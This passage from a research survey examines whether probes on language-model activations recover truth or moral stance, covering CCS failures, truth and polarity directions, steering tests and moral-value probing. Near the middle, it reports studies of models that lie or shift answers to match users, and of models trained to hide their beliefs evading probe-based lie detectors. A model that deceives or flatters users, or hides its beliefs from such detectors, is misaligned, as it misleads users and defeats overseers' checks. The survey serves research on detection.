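Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these requirements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by

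p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The probe's two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. This is the lowest possible loss, even though the probe outputs "yes" for every question that mentions an animal and "no" for all the others.

They also proved that a probe's answers can be reversed on any chosen set of questions without changing the loss. For example, if a probe outputs 0.9 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation, replacing each output p with 1 − p gives 0.1 and 0.8. This reverses the answer, and the new pair is just as consistent. The proof uses a symmetrical version of the confidence loss, because the original favours low outputs for no good reason.

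The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a single direction can express them. In practice, what a probe learns depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a review and the label "positive" or "negative", and they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end. The probes identified sentiment well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent when it was added. Many of the CCS probes then separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

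Real data are unlikely to contain such random words, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They told the model that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word attributed to Alice matched the label. In either case, the probes satisfied the consistency requirement without identifying the review's sentiment.

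The requirement may not even be why CCS works. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which the differences between the paired activations vary most. Farquhar and colleagues found that its classifications matched those of CCS more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would explain. CCS's performance seems to come mostly from the paired sentences, with little contribution from the two losses.

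### Removing distractions

"Banana" doesn't cancel out when the two versions of a question are compared, even though it appears in both. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this is because a model may also represent combinations of features, such as a "positive" label followed by "Banana". These combinations differ between the two versions, and subtracting one average from the whole "positive" set doesn't remove them.

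Their solution is to average the two activation vectors of each pair, group pairs with similar averages into clusters, and normalise each cluster separately. Prompts with "Banana" should end up in one cluster and prompts with "Shed" in another, so subtracting each cluster's own averages should remove the effect of the word. The difference between a true and a false answer should survive, because the clustering uses only each pair's average, which doesn't reflect that difference.

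In Mistral 7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53 to 77 per cent with random words in the prompts, and from 56 to 77 per cent with Alice's opinion. A probe trained with labels reached 94 and 85 per cent respectively. Laurito and colleagues found that distractions generally affected ordinary CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

Cluster normalisation didn't make CCS less sensitive to the instructions in the prompt. With normalisation, its accuracy on a set of claims that included common misconceptions was 65 per cent with a plain prompt and 76 per cent when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith who was told not to fall for myths. The figures without normalisation were almost the same. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from its prediction of what a character would know.

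### Probes that fail on "not"

The paired statements in these tests ended in different answers, but they didn't have to contain "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested actual negations with LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained probes on labelled affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on a topic left out of the training. The table gives the probes' accuracy at three layers near the end of the network.

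| Test topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Before the further training, five of the six results on negated statements were below 50 per cent. A probe that had learned nothing useful would have been right about half the time, so these probes had picked up something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The further training included the affirmative versions of the test statements and labelled negations from the other topic, but the probes still did only a little better than chance afterwards.

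CCS failed in a different way. Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its accuracy was 50 to 57 per cent. At two of the three layers, its average output was at least 0.96 for affirmative statements and less than 0.04 for negated ones, whether they were true or not. CCS is trained, in effect, to find two opposite groups, and here it separated the sentences with "not" from those without. Normalisation should make this harder because it gives the two sets the same average, and a strictly linear probe can't fully separate such sets. But the probe in this test had an additional layer, which allows more complicated boundaries.

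Levinstein and Herrmann also give a general argument against relying on consistency. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, equals 1. The same holds for "true and socially acceptable to assert", so consistency can't distinguish these properties from truth. Labels don't solve the problem, because researchers can confidently label only uncontroversial statements, and for those statements these properties nearly coincide with truth.

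### Truth and polarity

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the probes may have detected how closely the things mentioned in a statement are associated. A close association correlates with truth in statements such as "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in negated statements such as "Paris is not in France".

Their solution was to train probes with labels on statements together with their opposites, so that association no longer predicts the label. They also used a very simple probe. Its direction is the average activation vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

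θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Adding negated statements about cities to the training data made probes more accurate on other datasets, mainly because they did better on negated statements about Spanish words. Probes also generalised better in larger models.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offer a more precise account. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. Along the general truth direction, G, true statements are on the same side whether or not they are negated. Along the polarity direction, P, the sides switch for negated statements. If A is the direction that separates true from false affirmative statements, and N the one that separates true from false negated statements, then in simplified form

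A = G + P

N = G − P

G is therefore half the sum of A and N, and P is half their difference. Similarly, the average and difference of the answers to two reversed questions separate a stance from a bias. The next table uses invented coordinates that are twice as large along P as along G.

| Statement | Along G | Along P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
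| Paris is not in Japan (true) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate G from P, so suppose it simply adds the two coordinates. It then classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If the coordinates along G were twice as large, the same probe would classify all four statements correctly. The coordinate along P is positive whenever the statement names a city and the country it is in, so in this example we can't distinguish it from the association that Marks and Tegmark describe.

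Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector that estimates both directions from labelled affirmative and negated statements. According to an online summary that shares the paper's title, *Truth is universal*, the detector classified simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy. It also detected 95 per cent of lies in scenarios where Llama 3 8B produced the lie itself, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary labelled probe and 73 per cent for CCS. According to a discussion of the summary, though, the general direction might itself be a mixture of other features. Vicidomini (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* that, in small models, the number of dimensions needed also depends on the model's knowledge.

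Models may not represent "false" as the exact opposite of "true" either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, fitted a separate direction for each in 16 models. Exactly opposite directions would have a cosine similarity of −1, but the values were less negative, especially for the probe that generalised better. A low reading for "true" therefore shouldn't automatically count as a reading of "false".

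### The choice of layer and model

These studies probably disagree partly because the researchers looked at different layers of the network. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model. As early as layer 4, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect at telling true from false in new statements of the same kind. But at layers 4 to 10, probes trained on these statements ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUC close to 0, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on the same kind of statements in the middle layers ranked negated statements correctly.

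The two directions account for this change. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 per cent. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional description as a stage in the model's processing, not a universal fact about how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were at first opposite, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

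In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to the models instead. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested the probes on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and post-trained | 4 of 6 |
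| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 6 of 6 |

They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes can find the truth direction where one exists. As a control, they gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights, and probes on one topic had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes therefore weren't creating the pattern.

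The trend is plausible, but the test for success was lenient because any AUC above 0.5 counted. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity direction was as strong as the general one. A layer slightly later might have produced fewer failures on that model. The same could be true of other models, so the table may partly reflect how well the chosen layer suited each one.

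Post-training also affects how well a probe reads negated statements. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock found that probes could decode the truth of every negated statement about two thirds of the way through the layers. But a probe trained on simple statements ranked the negated ones backwards in both models. Its sensitivity, the distance between the readings for true and false statements in standard deviations, was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. Fine-tuning the models on example replies raised it to +0.69 and +3.05. The Apertus base model also answered negated statements backwards, but Laubrock didn't test whether its answers followed the probe's readings from one statement to the next.

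The recovery that Poulis and colleagues found in the middle layers may therefore be less dependable in base models, since they tested only post-trained ones. It does occur in at least one base model, LLaMA-2-13B. But sentence scores are most natural for base models, so anyone who wants to check them with a probe would have to test the probe on negated statements in the particular model being scored.

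### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model treats a statement as true. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to predicting share prices by reversing everything said by an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions would be excellent, but the uncle wouldn't believe them, and he would still invest according to his own beliefs. For a pattern of activations to represent truth, the model has to use it in producing its output.

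Marks and Tegmark tested this by changing activations. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a few statements about Spanish words, each marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by an unmarked one. They shifted the activations at the end of the unmarked statement along a truth direction learned from statements about cities. They then measured how much this changed the difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE", which is close to an answer-word score. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model treated a false statement just like a true one, or the reverse.

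| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Difference of averages, cities only | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary labelled probe, cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| CCS, cities and their negations | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Difference of averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements with about equal accuracy, but their directions had very different effects, so accuracy is a poor guide to what the model uses. The direction with the largest effect came from a dataset about a different subject, which is good evidence that the model uses something fairly general to judge statements. It's less clear that this is truth. A direction that separated likely from unlikely text also had a large effect, perhaps because true statements about Spanish words are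 usually more likely. Marks and Tegmark add that their simple statements can't be used to distinguish truth from common belief.

### Where truth directions stop generalising

The dispute is mostly resolved for simple factual statements. Levinstein and Herrmann were right that a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail badly on negated ones. But in reasonably capable models, a probe trained at a suitable layer on labelled examples of both kinds can separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when they are negated.

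Statements that require some calculation are harder for probes to classify. Poulis and colleagues tested "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on these statements had an AUC of 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on the lists of five. The model's internal states evidently contained some information about the answer, but not along the direction learned from the shorter lists. Probes trained on sums with two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on sums with three.

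The truth direction can also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, they found a direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question. Different wordings of the instruction produced similar directions, so the difference came mainly from whether the prompt included any instruction to assess the statement. They tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger ones.

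In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end in a lie, but poorly to longer ones. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report that directions separating a model's correct answers from its mistakes also fail to transfer between tasks. This is a somewhat different problem, because a model may make a mistake without representing its answer as false.

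Probes have particular trouble detecting lies that involve the user's beliefs. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes transferred well between five basic kinds of truth and to most existing tests of honesty. But when a model changed its answer to match what the user believed, their AUC was only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the domains together did well, so the domains may share a direction that probes trained on narrower data miss.

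The hardest test is a model trained to state what it doesn't believe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, probes and a detector based on log-probabilities both did better on more capable models. Both kinds of detector did much worse on 13 models trained to hide beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 82 per cent when lies and honest answers were weighted equally, and this was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Probes can therefore fail when they would be most useful, which is when a model's output doesn't match what it believes.

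## Probes for moral and value statements

Norms, unlike simple facts, have no agreed list of right answers to test a probe on. An accurate probe trained on people's moral verdicts has learned to predict those people's verdicts. If researchers train a probe without labels, they have to find out afterwards what it has learned.

### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a direction in BERT that separates acceptable from unacceptable actions. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and used a version of BERT that represents a whole sentence as one vector. Principal component analysis of these vectors gave a direction that accounted for about 26 per cent of their variation, and they called it the moral direction. The score of a new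 phrase is its position along this direction:

score = u · m

Here u is the phrase's vector and m is the moral direction. The scores were rescaled so that "killing people" got −1.0. "Killing time" got +0.4, so the score doesn't depend on the verb alone. Across 117 questions, the scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online.

The analysis used no labels, but Schramowski and colleagues chose verbs that earlier work had placed at the positive end, the negative end or in between, and this choice partly took the place of labels. With randomly chosen verbs, the first component accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation, and its correlation with people's answers was at most moderate. Individual scores could also differ greatly from people's answers. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, although the students were evenly split and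 most of the online participants approved. Schramowski and colleagues say that the scores reflect the people who wrote BERT's training text and shouldn't be used as moral advice.

Comparing a norm with its negation raises a further problem because this method rates actions rather than norms, and the difference matters whenever a sentence contains "not".

| Sentence | Is the action good? | Is the norm widely accepted? |
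|---|---|---|
| You should help a lost child | yes | yes |
| You should not help a lost child | yes | no |
| You should hit a lost child | no | no |
| You should not hit a lost child | no | yes |

A probe that responds only to the action gives both sentences in a polarity pair the same reading. Researchers who train a probe only on "should" sentences can't tell which of the two columns it has learned, because the columns agree for those sentences. Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements had the same weakness.

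### Four inputs for each pair

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* uses statements with and without "not" and trains its probes without labels. It pairs each harmful statement with a safe one. The paper calls a pair antagonistic if one statement negates the other, as in "Immigrants all want to change our way of life" and "Not all immigrants want to change our way of life". In concurrent pairs, the two statements are worded independently, as in "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

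The researchers make two versions of each statement, one with "Yes" added and one with "No", which gives four inputs per pair. They then train an ordinary CCS probe to give the two versions of a statement outputs that add up to 1. The best feature of the design is that this training doesn't connect the safe statement with the harmful one, so it is a real test of whether the probe treats them as opposites.

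Let S⁺ and S⁻ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and with "No", and H⁺ and H⁻ the outputs for the harmful statement. The two measures are

Polar Consistency = ½ [(S⁺ − H⁻)² + (S⁻ − H⁺)²] × sign(S⁺ − H⁺) × sign(H⁻ − S⁻)

Contradiction Index = S⁺ × H⁺ + S⁻ × H⁻

The sign function is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Accepting the safe statement should score about the same as rejecting the harmful one, so in a consistent probe S⁺ is close to H⁻ and both squares are small. Polar Consistency is therefore best near zero, despite its name. It is negative when the "Yes" versions favour one statement and the "No" versions favour the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe shows acceptance of both statements or rejection of both.

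Suppose the outputs are S⁺ = 0.92, S⁻ = 0.08, H⁺ = 0.11 and H⁻ = 0.89. Polar Consistency is ½ [0.03² + (−0.03)²], or about 0.001, and both signs are positive. The Contradiction Index is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89, or about 0.17. The first three rows of the next table are the paper's illustrations, and the last three are further invented cases.

| Probe | S⁺ | S⁻ | H⁺ | H⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
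|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accepts both | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | +0.62 | 0.81 |
| Accepts both, H⁺ slightly higher | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.11 | −0.64 | 0.83 |

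An undecided probe gets a perfect Polar Consistency of zero, and only the Contradiction Index of 0.50 shows that it is undecided. The researchers recognise this and recommend reading both measures together with the probe's accuracy. Polar Consistency is also unstable when a probe accepts both statements. In the last two rows, a change of 0.02 in one output moves it from +0.62 to −0.64, so large positive and negative values could cancel out in an average over many pairs.

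Neither measure shows which statement the probe favours, since the first two rows have nearly the same values. Accuracy can show this, but calculating it requires someone to label the statements as harmful or safe, even though the probe is trained without labels.

### Replacing "not" with a meaningless token

The researchers tested 16 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Guessing would have given an accuracy of 50 per cent.

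| Models | Layers with at least 62.5% accuracy | Layers with at least 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine small models (BERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo versions) | 19% | 1.6% |
| Seven larger models (Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 versions) | 52.4% | 28% |

The post-trained version of Gemma 2 9B was among the best, with accuracy above 80 per cent and a Contradiction Index below 0.4. Among the larger models, the post-trained versions generally had higher accuracy and a lower Contradiction Index than the base versions. BERT's results varied most from layer to layer.

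Even the successful probes gave outputs with only moderate confidence. In the larger models' layers with at least 75 per cent accuracy, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41. A perfectly consistent probe would get this value with outputs of 0.71 and 0.29.

To check whether the probes depended on the negation, the researchers replaced "not" with "ttt", as in "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average. Switching between the set built with negations and the set that also included independent wordings changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. Without "not", the separation between harmful and safe statements collapsed in GPT-2 Large but stayed much the same in a version of DeBERTa trained to detect hate speech, which apparently relied on other words.

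The word "not" was also about equally common in both groups, appearing in 52.8 per cent of the harmful statements and 47.5 per cent of the safe ones. A probe that detected only this word would have been right about 53 per cent of the time. This balance makes the test clearly better than one where every negated sentence belongs to the same group.

But "ttt" isn't a neutral replacement for "not", because a strange string can itself disturb a model's activations. The results varied with the replacement, and in the small models "////" made both measures useless. In models that separated the statements well, every replacement lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that "not" affects the readings, though it doesn't show that "not" changes them in the way a negation should.

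### Whether harmful and safe statements are norms

Most of these statements aren't norms. For example, "Women are not suited for leadership roles" is a false and offensive claim about women. A probe that separates such statements from their safe counterparts could be detecting truth, politeness or how often people publicly reject a claim.

The dataset contains a few norms, such as "Men should not show vulnerability". That norm is paired with "Men can show vulnerability and be respected", which combines a permission with a prediction about other people's reactions, even though the pair comes from the set that is supposed to contain only negations. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a probe can tell a norm from its negation.

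The design would work for norms if the sentence pairs were better. Researchers could use "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong", which cannot both be true or both be false, and include enough acceptable actions that "not" appears equally often in accepted and rejected norms. With "should" and "should not", a low reading for both sentences might only mean that the action is optional, but the measures would count it as a contradiction.

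### Moral goodness and other kinds of goodness

Even a probe that classifies norms correctly might be detecting a more general kind of approval than moral approval. For example, "You should inspect your tent before a camping trip" is sensible advice, but few people would call it a moral duty. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) tested whether models use the same components for both kinds of judgement.

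One study used pairs of phrases that differ in only a few tokens, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Five people rated the pairs without knowing what the study was about. Of the 227 pairs that passed, 80 were moral, 107 involved prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and 40 described how good a thing was. Each phrase was followed by "is morally" or just "is", and the models completed the sentence. The score was the total probability of 14 words such as "right" and "acceptable" minus that of 14 words such as "wrong" and "bad", so it resembles an answer-word score.

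Liga and colleagues then intervened on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one:

1. They ran the model on the worse phrase, such as the one about mocking the child.
2. They repeated the run with one head's output copied from the run on the better phrase.
3. They recorded how much the score changed.

Doing this for every head shows how the total effect is divided among them:

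share of a head = size of its effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

Liga and colleagues had already used a separate set of pairs to identify ten heads that influenced moral answers in each of 14 open-weight models. If these heads specialised in morality, their share should have been larger for moral pairs than for the others. Averaged over the models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.07, and 0.90 without it.

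This evidence is causal because changing the heads changed the answers. With "morally" in the prompt, removing the ten heads' contribution reduced the preference for the better phrase by 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on other normative pairs. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgements, the same change reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent. Removing ten random heads took away only 1 to 3 per cent.

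In a second intervention, closer to what a probe measures, Liga and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between the better and worse versions of the non-moral normative pairs. Adding this direction to the activations made all 14 models rate moral, non-moral normative and descriptive phrases more favourably. The directions calculated from moral pairs and from non-moral normative pairs were also similar, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. A probe trained on right and wrong actions is therefore likely to react to wise and foolish ones too.

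The models represented the kind of norm involved. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they ranked people's chosen category highest for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or swapping the direction that carries this information weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11 per cent. Information specific to morality therefore had a small causal effect.

These findings are limited as evidence about likelihood comparisons. When the models chose between the two phrases by answering "A" or "B", the ten heads mattered more than every random set of heads in only about half of the models. The shared mechanism seems to operate mainly when models give verdicts in words like "right" and "wrong". The post-trained models also completed plain text without their usual chat format, and each pair contained two different actions rather than a norm and its negation.

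The study also shows how easily a component can seem specific to moral content. In one small Llama model, 442 of 512 attention heads had a significantly larger effect on moral phrases than on neutral ones before Liga and colleagues adjusted for the overall size of the effects. They also examined features found by sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler parts. Many features that seemed to detect moral content mostly reacted to the word "morally". When a descriptive phrase, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, ended in "is morally", these features responded 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as they did to moral phrases.

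### When one kind of value distorts another

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that many models confuse the goodness of a sentence with the goodness of a deed. Shared components don't have to cause this mistake, since people can call both good without confusing them.

In one study, researchers described 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, with four levels of grammatical error each. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a grammar scale from −10 to +10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a correctly written sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water with retirement savings.

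In a second set, the sentences mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. The models' estimates of economic value rose with the morality of the action. For GPT-5.4 nano, economic ratings correlated at 0.46 with people's moral ratings and at about 0.6 with the logarithm of the object's price. The confusion between grammar and morality appeared mostly in open-weight models, but some small commercial models also confused economic value with morality.

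Cho and colleagues considered whether the correlation between grammar and moral ratings might arise because ungrammatical sentences and descriptions of terrible deeds could both be unlikely text. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity was related to the grammar ratings but hardly to the moral ones. When they chose sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammar, the correlation between the ratings was still 0.40.

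These correlations are between ratings, but the models' internal states showed a similar pattern. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. The results depended heavily on the layer, though. In the same model, the correlation between the moral and economic directions was +0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17.

To test for a causal effect, Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of the models' activations while the models rated grammar or economic value. At the best layer, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Its grammar ratings also moved closer to people's. Moral information had evidently been interfering with both tasks. Removing the moral component had not worked reliably even in their validation tests, so the result depends on reversing it, which is a rather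 strong intervention.

Moral ratings followed people's moral judgements closely and hardly changed with grammar, so the confusion went mostly in one direction. This is mildly reassuring for anyone probing polarity pairs, since an awkwardly worded norm may still get the right moral reading. However, moral content could also influence a separate measure of wording used to correct that reading.

### Permissive and prohibitive directions

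*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, October 2026) tried to separate a verdict from the kind of reason the question invites. Some questions asked whether an action was acceptable after mentioning a social rule, and others after mentioning effects on the people involved. According to existing benchmarks, the correct answer was "permissive" for half of each kind and "prohibitive" for the other half. A probe for the verdict therefore can't succeed just by detecting the kind of question.

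Shi trained linear probes on post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In Qwen, positions along the permissive/prohibitive direction correlated at 0.86 with the benchmark verdict and 0.02 with the kind of question. For the rule/consequence direction, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.90. The other two models gave similar results. These figures are correlational, and they describe the benchmark's verdicts, not necessarily the model's. On the benchmark test questions, the verdict probe was right every time, while Qwen's own answers were right only 61 per cent of the time.

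That gap could mean that Qwen's answers left out something its internal states contained, or that the probe had learned cues specific to the datasets. Shi tested the second possibility for the rule/consequence probe with 32 newly written questions. Accuracy fell from 100 to 59 per cent, while a simple keyword search reached 75 per cent. The probe's perfect scores on familiar kinds of question were therefore a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

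Shi also added each direction to Qwen's activations and measured the change in a score that compared the answer words "acceptable" and "yes" with "unacceptable" and "no". On questions with a permissive verdict, pushing toward one end of the rule/consequence direction raised the score by 2.2, while pushing toward the prohibitive end of the verdict direction lowered it by only 1.1. The rule/consequence direction barely correlated with the verdict, yet it had about twice the effect of the direction that identified the verdict. As with truth directions, a probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much its direction affected the answers.

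Intervening on the directions can change Qwen's answers, but removing either one had almost no selective effect, so neither seems necessary for Qwen to reach a verdict.

Research on moral foundations theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, provides more causal evidence of this kind. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for five foundations in 14 models. Adding a direction raised the model's questionnaire score for that foundation, and subtracting it lowered the score. The change was close to proportional in 68 of 70 cases, though this count is somewhat inflated because they chose the layer partly for how regularly the score responded. The results still show that such directions can influence answers to value questions in many models.

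### Finding labels that fit together

Probes read a model's activations, but the search for moral judgements without human labels can also use its probabilities. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, did this with internal coherence maximisation. The method looks for a set of "True" and "False" labels that a base model finds easy to predict from one another. It tries to maximise

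Σ log P(label of statement i | statement i, all other statements and their labels) − penalty for contradictions

Each term is the log-probability of an answer word, so the method is a relative of the answer-word score. The difference is that the prompt contains other statements that already have labels. The search goes as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few statements.
2. Propose a label for another statement, or a new label for an old one.
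3. Repair contradictions, such as calling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true.
4. Keep the change if it improves the total. Sometimes keep a worse one, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

Suppose a prompt labels "It's rude to interrupt people" true and "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" false. A base model can use these examples to predict the label of a statement about arriving late. If the labels were random, it would have no pattern to continue.

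Alizadeh and colleagues tested four base models on 2,024 statements from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements. Every model's labels matched the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time. The chat versions matched them less often when asked directly. On the ETHICS benchmark, the gain over the chat versions depended on the task.

| Model and task | Base model asked directly | Coherence method |
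|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, everyday morality | 65% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B, everyday morality | 67% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, utilitarian comparisons | 52% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, utilitarian comparisons | 49% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, utilitarian comparisons | 76% | 82% |

These large gains for everyday morality show that asking a base model one question at a time can badly underestimate what it has learned. The result is correlational evidence about what the model's probabilities contain, because it doesn't come from changing the model's activations.

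A probe for moral statements may simply have learned what most people say. Norm Bank records crowd workers' opinions, without any claim that they are right. English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the shorter scenarios in ETHICS, which excludes ambiguous ones. A model that predicted these workers' answers perfectly would score 100 per cent whether or not it shared their views. Both benchmarks are also public, so the models may have seen some of the answers during training.

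As with CCS, coherence can't show whether the method has found the model's own opinions or widely held ones, because "most people would agree" forms as coherent a pattern as "this is right". The new method is less prone than CCS to reversing the labels completely, which is unlikely because the model has already learned meanings for "True" and "False", but the labels don't distinguish the two kinds of opinion either.

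A third test shows how the choice of labels can cause a factual answer to be scored as a moral error. It combined human rights with 213 social groups, in statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". Alizadeh and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it didn't affirm the right. Base models failed in 12 per cent of cases, chat models in 10 per cent and the coherence method in 4 per cent. But the groups include people from North Korea, and one of the rights is to leave one's own country. An answer that North Koreans don't have this right may only describe their situation. Failures were much rarer when the statement used "should have the right", which supports this interpretation.

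Researchers could also apply the method to polarity pairs, with the penalty linking a norm to its negation. For "should" and "should not", the penalty would have to apply when both are called true but not when both are called false, since the action may be optional.

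## What would count as endorsing a norm

Suppose a norm scores well above its negation, and the result survives rewording, reversed questions and a check that the "not" has an effect. According to the last premise, the score then shows the model's own stance. But a high score could show any of five things:

1. People often state the norm.
2. The model has learned that people hold it.
3. The model predicts that the speaker in this particular text will state it.
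4. The assistant avows it, which means presenting it as its own view.
5. The model acts on it in other tasks.

To endorse a norm is to hold it as one's own. Frequency, knowledge of other people's opinions and predictions about a speaker fall short of that. Avowals and actions can be evidence of it, but they can also disagree with each other. Take the norm "You should finish everything on your plate", with invented results:

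| What the score could show | Possible test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Often stated | a base model's sentence score | +2.0 |
| Known to be held | ask what share of parents agree today | 25 per cent |
| Expected of this speaker | sentence score after "My grandmother always told us:" | +4.5 |
| Avowed | ask the assistant for its view | 95 of 100 replies disagree |
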